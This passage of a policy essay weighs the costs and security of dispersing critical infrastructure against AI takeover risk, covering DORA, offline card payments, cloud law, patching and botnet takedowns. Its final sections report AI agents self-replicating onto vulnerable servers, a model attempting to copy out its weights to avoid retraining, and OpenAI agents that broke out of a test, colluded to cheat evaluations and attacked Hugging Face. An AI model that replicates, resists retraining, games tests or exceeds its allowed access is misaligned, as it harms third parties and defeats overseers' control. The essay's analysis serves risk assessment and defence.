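The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank (ECB) attributed about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). The two figures don't conflict, because they count different kinds of events at different sets of firms. Both imply that most failures and incidents start inside the firms themselves, although a failure at a large supplier can affect many firms at once.

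The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92 percent of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These results are discouraging almost two years after DORA began to apply, but a bank with deficiencies may still have working backups, and closer inspection tends to uncover more problems. To measure the law's effect, we would need comparable scores from before 2025 or from similar banks that the law doesn't cover.

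Large outages have still happened under supervision. When Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours in November 2026, the company had been on the EU's list for nearly a year and on the UK's for four months. This one failure is weak evidence against supervision, because nobody can count the outages it has prevented. But the cause was a hidden software fault, which is hard for an outside supervisor to find.

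### Whether the spares share software

A register of contracts can reveal that 50 banks depend on one supplier, which no single bank could see. It is less useful for finding a program that several suppliers use. A bank may keep its main system with one cloud provider and its backup with another, but a faulty update like CrowdStrike's could stop both systems if they run the same security software.

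When a bank restores backup data on its own systems, DORA requires it to use equipment physically and logically separate from the original. This prevents a fault from spreading over a connection between the two, but both can still contain the same fault. The EU grid regulation requires operators to have spare tools for monitoring and switching their grids, but it doesn't require the spares to differ from the main tools. Rules like these do little to reduce *c* in the formula for ten regional operators, which is the chance that an attacker finds a flaw common to all ten.

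Requirements to test the backups also vary. Grid operators must review their continuity plans every year, but they can do this without ever running the grid from the spare control room. DORA's yearly tests are better, though their value depends on which failure the testers choose. A bank that only practices losing its supplier could be unprepared for a supplier that keeps running but returns wrong information. Amazon's support site was caught out by this kind of failure in October 2025.

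The ECB found that malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents. Regulators who set priorities by past incidents will therefore prepare mainly for accidents, which some people close to the industry think is becoming dangerous. In December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers to AI-driven attacks and for action on large technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws. The same week, *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that European supervisors expect AI companies to be overseen directly under DORA. That would at least let supervisors see banks' growing dependence on a few AI models.

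### Swedish cards that work without a network

Swedes pay for most things by card and use little cash. In 2025 card payments worked offline only to a limited extent, and contactless and phone payments didn't work offline at all, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, is legally responsible for ensuring that people can pay in a crisis or war. It brought banks, card networks and shops together, and they reached an agreement in October 2025.

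The system went live on schedule on July 1, 2026. According to Riksbank's *Offline payments*, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase without contacting the bank. The shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. The shop then receives its money and the bank charges the customer's account.

Two limits restrict how much the bank can lose if the customer's account is empty. Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets the first at no less than 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase, and the bank bears any loss up to that amount. The second limit applies to the running total of offline purchases, which the card's chip stores and resets after an online payment. It should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. Because the chip keeps the total, a customer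 can't spend the same allowance twice with one card. But each card on an account has its own allowance, so the bank's possible loss grows with the number of cards.

The arrangement covers only food, medicine and fuel at staffed stations, and it mostly excludes people under 18 and customers whose banks don't let them overdraw. The parties promise only that they "shall strive to" carry out their parts. Seven banks had joined by July 2026, one more than in the original working group, and the Riksbank was still urging others to sign up (Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026)). The Riksbank is also studying an offline version of Swish, Sweden's popular phone payment service.

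The chips help against an attacker who cuts the network or disables a bank's servers, because they can still approve purchases. But central systems still prepare the cards and terminals. Banks can change a card's offline limit by sending it commands, and payment processors configure the shops' terminals. An attacker who captured those systems weeks in advance could presumably switch off the offline function before cutting the network. Terminals also need electricity, and all the cards follow one chip standard.

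Cash doesn't share these weaknesses. The Riksbank's governor has urged people to keep both cash and physical cards, and to use them regularly. Regular use is sensible because a PIN that someone hasn't typed for two years is an untested backup. The parties installed the system on time, but a week of offline trading in one region would be a better test of it.

### The proposed EU law on cloud providers

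The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, addresses the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers. According to the proposal, three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. The Commission worries that foreign laws could give other governments access to European data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt services.

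EU countries would have to assess which public activities help preserve public order and assign each a required level of independence from foreign control. Public bodies could then buy only cloud services recognized at the required level, unless no reasonable alternative existed or the cost would be disproportionate. If an assessment required them to change provider, they would have up to 12 months to do so. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, although the Commission could later require them to.

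The law was still under negotiation in mid-November 2026. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and call it discriminatory.

Some critics want the law to go further. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law will probably preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public activities would need only the lowest level of independence, American providers could still qualify for the second level, and the assessments would ignore dependence on foreign hardware.

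The clause on the number of providers matters most for dispersal. Governments would only have to consider whether using several providers is appropriate, while Irion and Warso would make using several the default. Without that default, a ministry could comply by moving everything from one American company to one European company, which would still leave all its systems under a single provider's control.

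## What dispersal costs in money, efficiency and security

A ministry that hires a second cloud provider and a town that buys its own generator both pay for capacity they hope not to need. Few researchers have estimated what dispersal costs as a defense. The best figures come from power engineers, individual companies and trade economists who were studying other questions.

### Local power against grid power

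In 2018 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory collected the construction costs of microgrids across the United States. Community microgrids cost an average of $2.1 million per megawatt of installed equipment, and those at commercial sites cost $4.05 million.

Electricity also costs more to produce in small plants. The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that unsubsidized solar power cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour from a large plant and $81 to $217 from community and commercial systems. But US households paid about $165 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity in 2024, because their bills also cover the wires. So rooftop panels can save their owners money even though solar farms produce power more cheaply. Someone still has to pay for the wires, though, if the household keeps its grid connection as a backup.

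The town in the earlier battery example uses 1 megawatt, but its waterworks and clinic need only 100 kilowatts. At the laboratory's average prices, a microgrid for the whole town would cost $2.1 million to $4.05 million, while one for just the waterworks and clinic would cost $210,000 to $405,000. The smaller one would probably cost more than that, because the costs of design work and control equipment don't fall in proportion to capacity.

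### One cloud, two clouds or none

Leaving a large provider can save money. The software company 37signals moved most of its work from Amazon's cloud to servers it bought for about $700,000. In October 2024 its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson, an outspoken critic of cloud computing, reported that the yearly cloud bill had fallen from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. But the company had steady demand and staff who already knew how to run servers. A ticket seller whose traffic jumps a hundredfold on certain mornings would have to own machines that sit idle the rest of the time.

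Using two clouds at once usually costs more than using one, but no good general figure exists because the extra cost depends on what a firm duplicates. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for one cloud. A complete, constantly running second copy would add roughly another million, plus the engineers' time to keep both versions working alike. If essential systems account for a tenth of the bill, duplicating only those would add about $100,000. Firms also pay to move data out of a cloud. Amazon's standard price has been 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes sent out each month, or about $900 for the full 10 terabytes. This charge is trivial for payroll records but can be significant for a video archive.

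### Making more at home

Economists have modeled dispersal on a much larger scale for supply chains. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that policies to make supply chains more domestic could cut world trade by over 18 percent and world output by more than 5 percent. With world output somewhat above $110 trillion a year, the loss would exceed $5.5 trillion. Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns* reports that Canada and the United Kingdom could each lose over 10 percent of their output. India and China would lose least, and no country in the model would gain.

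Despite the expense, the more domestic system was "no more resilient to shocks" than the interconnected one in output, production or consumption, according to the OECD's review, as quoted by the Baltic Exchange. The OECD's *Resilient supply chains* adds that output became more volatile in more than half of the economies modeled. A country that buys only from its own factories has no foreign suppliers to turn to when a flood or strike closes those factories.

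This is strong evidence against trying to make everything at home, but weak evidence about the proposals in AI safety. The policies in the model include higher tariffs and subsidies for domestic producers, which are quite different from keeping a spare pump or buying from three foreign suppliers instead of one. The OECD also tested ordinary economic shocks, which differ from a hostile AI shutting down world trade. In that case, a country with some domestic production might be better off.

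### What inspectors found at US water utilities

The loss of security from dispersal is harder to express in money. Every independent operator needs someone to change passwords, install updates and notice intruders. Many of the more than 150,000 US water and wastewater systems can't afford one. About 97 percent of public drinking water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in May 2024 that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic legal requirements to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. Some utilities still used default passwords, had all their staff share one login, or let former employees keep their access.

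In November 2024 the agency's inspector general published the results of an outside scan of 1,062 drinking water systems serving about 193 million people. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9 percent), which served about 27 million people. The scanned systems were mostly large, but the gap between 9 and 70 percent doesn't prove that large utilities are safer, because the scan covered only what is visible from the internet, while the inspectors also checked whether a utility had done its paperwork.

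Attackers have repeatedly exploited weaknesses like these. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices from the same manufacturer, at least 34 of them in US water and wastewater systems. Many still used their default password. In January 2024, intruders made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. The attackers of July 2026 again got in through controllers exposed to the internet.

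The damage in each town stayed local, as supporters of dispersal would expect. But the whole sector had nearly three years after Aliquippa to take its controllers off the internet, and no one could do it for everyone.

Small operators are tempted to centralize because security staff are expensive. Hiring one security engineer at $150,000 for each of 150,000 water systems would cost $22.5 billion a year. If every 50 systems shared an engineer, the cost would fall to $450 million. A shared engineer would be well placed to find common weaknesses, but an intruder who stole that engineer's login might get into all 50 systems. Utilities could avoid much of that risk by having the engineer watch for intruders and send out fixes, while allowing only local staff to install the fixes or operate the pumps.

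### Elections run by thousands of offices

US elections are a more encouraging case. About 10,000 counties, cities and towns run them, with different procedures and equipment. In 2016 Russian hackers broke into Illinois's voter registration database and probed election systems elsewhere. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that Russia had probably targeted all 50 states, but it found no evidence that anyone had changed votes. Dispersal may be only part of the reason, because the Russians may not have tried to change any votes.

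An attacker who wants to falsify a national election result usually has to alter counts in many places without being detected in any of them. Most jurisdictions also have paper ballots that officials can recount by hand, so a flaw in the machines need not affect the final result. Water supply is different because each town is a worthwhile target on its own, and an attacker who floods even one street has achieved its aim.

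The protection has gaps. Three companies have supplied the equipment that most American voters use, so the machines vary less than the offices that run the elections. A close election can also depend on a few places. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined margin of under 43,000 votes, and without those three states he would not have had an Electoral College majority. An attacker who only wants people to distrust the result might need just one well-publicized break-in.

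### Marlinspike's argument against decentralized systems

Moxie Marlinspike, who led the development of Signal, argued in *Reflections* (moxie0, 2016) that decentralized systems change too slowly to survive. He was discussing federated services such as email, in which anyone can run a server and all the servers exchange messages under common rules. Thousands of independent operators have to adopt any improvement to those rules. He pointed out that engineers had spent 20 years trying to move the internet to a second version of its basic protocol, with limited success, while WhatsApp gave over a billion people end-to-end encryption with a single software update.

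In his view, optional extensions don't solve this problem, because if one person's app lacks a feature, everyone who talks to that person has to do without it. He also doubted that federation disperses much power, because he ran his own email server and nearly every message still had Gmail at the other end. People could instead get some protection by switching apps, which is fairly easy when their contacts are phone numbers stored on their own phones. If a central provider published its software, dissatisfied users could also set up a rival service.

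Matrix is an open messaging network of the kind Marlinspike thought could not compete. Its co-founder Matthew Hodgson accepted much of the criticism in his reply, *On privacy versus freedom* (2020). His team had built a centralized system before, and matching its features with Matrix took about six times as long. About 35 percent of Matrix's visible active users were on one server. Some independently written apps had missing or unreviewed encryption. The team was still working to turn on encryption by default when he wrote, years after WhatsApp's update.

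Hodgson argued that Matrix could release new features as fast as its centralized rivals once it had good procedures for agreeing on them. But his main argument was that users should be free to choose their server, country and app and still reach everyone. Users of a closed service have to trust its present and future owners, and the service may be the most valuable target on the internet.

Marlinspike acknowledged that federation appeals to people partly because it stops a provider from imposing a harmful change. This protection matters most for takeover, because whoever can strengthen a billion people's encryption in one update can also remove it that way. He thought the loss of adaptability outweighed the benefit, and for a messaging company with competitors, he may be right. A control system for pumps doesn't need new features every month, so slow change does less harm there. But it does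 need security fixes, and his objection fully applies to those.

### Patching after the surge in AI-found flaws

AI has made it more dangerous to fix software flaws slowly. By mid-November 2026, organizations that catalog these flaws had recorded over 100,000 new ones that year, more than twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Microsoft alone fixed 1,413 flaws in October and 1,093 in November.

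Attackers use only a small fraction of disclosed software flaws. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026) cites Google's count of flaws under active attack, which rose about 70 percent, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Even 18 is less than 0.2 percent of the 10,477 flaws disclosed in July. The difficulty for a small operator is knowing which flaws to fix first.

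Operators also have little time to patch vulnerabilities. According to the security company Rapid7, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). But a report by the credit rating agency Moody's put the median time to patch at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data date from February 2026, so both attackers and defenders may have become faster since. Moody's also expects AI to make smaller companies worth attacking by reducing the cost of each attack, which would remove some of the protection they get from being unimportant.

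An emergency in October 2026 tested both centralized and dispersed operators. A researcher using an OpenAI model found that two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites whose language is known, could let an attacker take over a web server. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, reports that the flaws had existed since at least 2012. The websites shared the same code even though they had millions of separate owners.

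PHP's developers illustrated Marlinspike's complaint. An outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, partly because some fixes would have required changes to many programs that other people maintained. Work stopped and restarted for months. The delay was also partly because few people on the team understood that part of the code and nobody yet knew how to turn the flaw into a working attack.

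The team sent fixes privately to the biggest web hosting companies before publishing them on October 21. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks this probably prevented a wave of mass hacking, although some attackers had found or stolen details of the flaws early. Cloudflare saw traffic aimed at the flaws and turned on protection for affected customers just before the public release (EconoTimes, *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes*, 2026). A few large companies could therefore protect many websites without their owners doing anything.

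The other owners had to install the update themselves. The security company Qualys counted 167 million PHP installations on its customers' systems, and 12 hours after disclosure only about one in a thousand had the update. Some governments took websites offline while they installed it. Whittaker attributes the slow progress partly to how decentralized the software is.

Each additional organization that handles a security fix can delay it. Ward cites a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system on many servers. Linux's developers fixed it on October 5, but Ubuntu, which packages Linux for users, had not passed on the fix by November 2. In the meantime anyone could study the published fix, and Ward notes that AI can now use a fix to work out how to attack machines that lack it.

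The repair backlog is clearest in the public ledger of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding software flaws with AI. On November 2, 2026, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes.

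The ledger makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs in open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company says it fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, where it didn't have to persuade anyone else. The comparison is rough, because an internal issue may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program.

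Human attention is also scarce. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Volunteers also have to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

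Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other AI models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. It will negotiate a different schedule for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. That exception is sensible, but it won't stop a hostile AI that finds the flaw independently from exploiting it before the agreed date.

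A survey by Chainguard, a company that sells secured software, casts some doubt on the idea that large organizations patch better. Chainguard asked 1,300 security leaders whether their organizations knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) reports that 66 percent said yes at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, compared with 27 percent at those with under $250 million. Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, attributes the big companies' difficulties to business priorities and the disruption that updates cause. Small companies more often had trouble testing patches.

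The word "knowingly" matters because a small firm may not know what it has left unpatched. Still, the survey suggests that size itself is not the advantage. A cloud provider patches quickly when it runs one shared service and can change it for every customer. A bank with thousands of old programs may patch more slowly than a dentist's office. The provider's speed also helps only if the update is sound, and CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update reached millions of computers just as quickly.

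### A break-even calculation

Suppose the world spent 0.1 percent of its output each year on dispersing essential systems. That is a little over $110 billion. Suppose also that an AI takeover would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output. The spending pays for itself if the yearly expected loss falls by at least as much as the spending costs. If Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly probability of takeover, the break-even point is

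Δ*p* × 10 = 0.001, so Δ*p* = 0.0001.

The program therefore has to reduce the yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 0.10 to 0.09 percent.

Fewer blackouts, shorter outages and faster recovery from ransomware lower this threshold, because they are worth money whether or not an AI attempts a takeover. If *c* is now the yearly cost and *b* the yearly value of these benefits, both as shares of world output, the required reduction is (*c* − *b*) / 10.

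| Yearly cost (share of output) | Everyday benefits (share of output) | Required cut in yearly chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.002 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.1% or more | None |
| 5%, as in the OECD's model | None | 0.5 percentage points |

If everyday benefits cover four-fifths of the program's cost, it has to prevent only a fifth as much risk to be worthwhile. Making supply chains domestic would cost 5 percent of output, so it would have to prevent fifty times as much risk as the basic program.

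The same arithmetic applies to a single town. A $300,000 microgrid for the waterworks and clinic costs $15,000 a year over 20 years, excluding interest and maintenance. If the town has ten hours of blackouts a year and each hour without those services does $1,000 of damage, the microgrid saves $10,000 a year, and other benefits must cover the remaining $5,000. With two hours of blackouts a year, they must cover $13,000. With 1,951 hours, as Ukraine had in 2025, a microgrid that kept running throughout would repay its price in about two months.

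The required reduction also depends on the assumed loss. If a takeover cost 100 years' output instead of ten, the required reduction would be ten times smaller. People who think a takeover might kill everyone may reject any estimate of the loss in years of output, and economists disagree about how much weight to give people who would have lived later.

### Why nobody can measure the probability

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so researchers have no record from which to calculate the yearly chance of one. Even if that chance stayed constant, they would need hundreds of thousands of years of observations to tell 0.10 percent from 0.09 percent by counting takeovers, and the chance changes with every generation of AI. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail.

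Surveys of experts can supply estimates of the risk of AI takeover, but the estimates vary widely, and few of the experts have estimated how much a spare pump or a second cloud provider would reduce that risk. We can still calculate how effective dispersal would have to be to justify its cost. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, it would have to prevent one takeover in a hundred to break even. At 0.1 percent it would have to prevent one in ten, and below 0.01 percent it could not pay for itself through takeover prevention even if it worked perfectly.

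Dispersal might even make takeover more likely. If separate control lowered the yearly chance of takeover by 0.03 percentage points and slower patching raised it by 0.02, the net reduction of 0.01 points would only just justify the program's cost. If slower patching raised it by 0.04 points instead, the program would cost money and increase the risk. Part of the budget should therefore go to helping small operators find and install fixes, which also has everyday benefits.

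### Which proposals pay for themselves

The table ranks the proposals by the share of their cost that everyday benefits are likely to offset. It leaves out d/acc as a whole because the program covers too many things, from air filters to cryptography, to have a single cost.

| Rank | Proposal | Everyday benefits | Costs that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested backups and manual controls for essential services | Shorter outages and recovery from ransomware, storms and mistakes | Staff time for drills and maintenance |
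| 2 | Local-first software | Work continues offline, and files outlast the company that made the app | Slower development and more responsibility for users |
| 3 | Distributed energy | Electricity every day, and fewer blackouts where they are common | Batteries and islanding equipment where blackouts are rare |
| 4 | A complete second cloud | Protection from rare large outages, and a stronger position in price talks | Up to a doubling of the bill |
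| 5 | Mostly domestic supply chains | No consistent gain in stability | Over 5 percent of world output |

Backups rank first because they can be cheap and because they are needed far more often after accidents than after attacks. This ranking is a judgment about the benefit to society, which may be far greater than the benefit to the firm that pays for them.

The bottom of the ranking is more certain than the rest because the OECD's estimated loss is so large that moderate errors in the model would not change it. The top is based on ordinary outages and simple arithmetic, not measured returns. Local-first software and distributed energy could easily swap places. Solar panels on a sunny roof may recover their full cost, while a battery bought only for emergencies in a city with a reliable grid may recover almost none. The Matrix team's estimate suggests that software without a central operator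 can take several times as long to build, but one team's estimate is weak evidence for a whole industry.

A high rank doesn't mean strong protection against takeover. Rooftop panels earn their owners money even if the manufacturer can switch them off remotely. A manual switch that blocks remote commands adds no income, so buyers who consider only their electricity bills will tend to leave it out.

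## Whether dispersed infrastructure helps a rogue AI hide

Dispersal may also make a rogue AI harder to shut down, a risk that nobody budgets for. In the earlier example, replacing one hub with ten regional operators raised an attacker's chance of gaining a foothold to 0.97. A rogue AI could use such footholds to keep copies of itself on thousands of poorly monitored machines with different owners, and nobody could then stop it by shutting down a single site.

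The danger depends on which machines can run a copy of the AI and how many copies would survive a cleanup. The closest precedent for such a cleanup is the long effort to shut down networks of hijacked computers.

### Takedowns of hijacked computers

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malware that lets a criminal control them, usually without the owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, a few central servers send commands to all the infected computers. Rustock, which sent a large share of the world's spam, worked this way. In March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals seized its servers from hosting companies in several American cities, and its spam stopped. Over the next three months the number of infected computers fell from about 1.6 million to about 700,000.

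Central command can even help defenders clean infected computers. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over the servers of another botnet, Emotet, and that April they used them to remove the malware. But criminals had Emotet running again by November.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In July 2013, the security company Symantec detached more than 500,000 of the roughly 1.9 million machines in one such botnet, ZeroAccess. But the operators were already sending out an update that fixed the weakness Symantec was using, and they kept most of the network.

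A large enough effort can still defeat a peer-to-peer botnet. In mid-2014 police from more than ten countries, together with security companies and university researchers, cut criminals off from Gameover Zeus, a network of 500,000 to a million computers. About six weeks later the US Justice Department reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all of it. But infections had fallen by only 31 percent.

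That is about 6 percent a week, almost the same pace as the Rustock cleanup. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the peer-to-peer design made it harder to cut off the commander but had little effect on how quickly owners cleaned their machines.

Remnants of a botnet can last for years. Conficker began spreading in late 2008, and within months a group of companies and researchers had blocked the internet addresses it was meant to receive orders from. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected, long after the criminals had abandoned them. National cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference.

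Removing every copy of a rogue AI becomes harder as the number of infected machines grows. Suppose a cleanup has a 99.9 percent chance of success on each machine, independently. With ten infected machines, there is a 99 percent chance of removing every copy. With 10,000, we should expect about ten copies to survive, and the chance of removing them all is about 1 in 22,000.

Conficker's remnants did little once no one controlled them, whereas any surviving copy of a capable AI could make its own plans. But a capable AI would have fewer computers to run on than ordinary malware, which is small enough to run on almost any of them.

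### What the replication tests have measured

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, analyzed "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Models at the time could not complete all the steps needed to replicate this way.

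RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures some of the steps separately. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tests. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access, the skills that matter most for hiding. The tests are simpler than the real tasks, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

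*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compares RepliBench with an experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts. Pan's team had given the model direct access to the target computer. Neither study had a model replicate repeatedly without help while having to find resources and avoid detection.

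Air and colleagues at Palisade Research came closer to that in May 2026. They told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they installed one of the Qwen models instead.

| Model giving the orders | Model copied | Runs that ended with a working copy |
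|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often, including the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. But its refusals were inconsistent, and people can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

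The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The larger Qwen model was less reliable. It succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first server, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. The researchers restarted each stage from a copy that had worked, so a chain of three with one attempt at each stage would succeed about once in a thousand times, though a real rogue AI could keep trying.

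Air and colleagues made the task easier than it would be outside the laboratory. Each server had one simple weakness, none of the usual defenses and enough graphics memory to run the model. The agents also knew which server to attack. The researchers didn't test whether agents could find suitable servers that were reachable and vulnerable, though they think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

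The supply of such servers matters more than the speed of copying. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while organizations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite. If 5,000 vulnerable machines could run the model and the number of copies doubled every hour, an AI starting from one copy would occupy them all within 13 hours. If owners had secured nine-tenths of the machines beforehand, the AI would fill the remaining 500 in nine hours. Securing machines would hardly slow the AI in this example, but it would leave the AI with a tenth of the computing power.

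The experiment measured what models can do when told to replicate. It is less clear whether they would try unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, versus 0.5 percent in the comparison group.

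AI companies have loosened their safety rules on autonomous replication even as test scores have risen. Anthropic's policy once listed replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require them, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

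### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

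OpenAI's technical report says the agents reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's own account, says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

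The agents used other people's computers and accounts to reach further targets. They ran commands through a testing program that a cloud company's customer had left open to the public, stored files elsewhere, and eventually ran code inside Hugging Face's data-processing system. But the models deciding what to do were still running on OpenAI's own hardware, so OpenAI could shut them down.

For almost two weeks, nobody knew that OpenAI should shut the agents down. Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it closed the flaws, removed the agents' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

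A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems, and on July 20 it linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped the evaluations that day. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

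OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test on June 27, but the staff on duty said there was no need to stop it. In early July the company took a compromised internal service offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later. On July 19 agents from a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Such remnants can therefore help a later AI even if they contain no copy of the earlier one.

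This all happened within the systems of one company, which had the authority to inspect every machine. Concentration made the shutdown possible once OpenAI understood the problem, but it didn't make the agents easy to notice. An organization independent of the one running the agents detected the attack, which is a point in favor of dispersal.

Hugging Face also benefited from running its own AI. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This supports Buterin's argument that defenders need models no company can withdraw.

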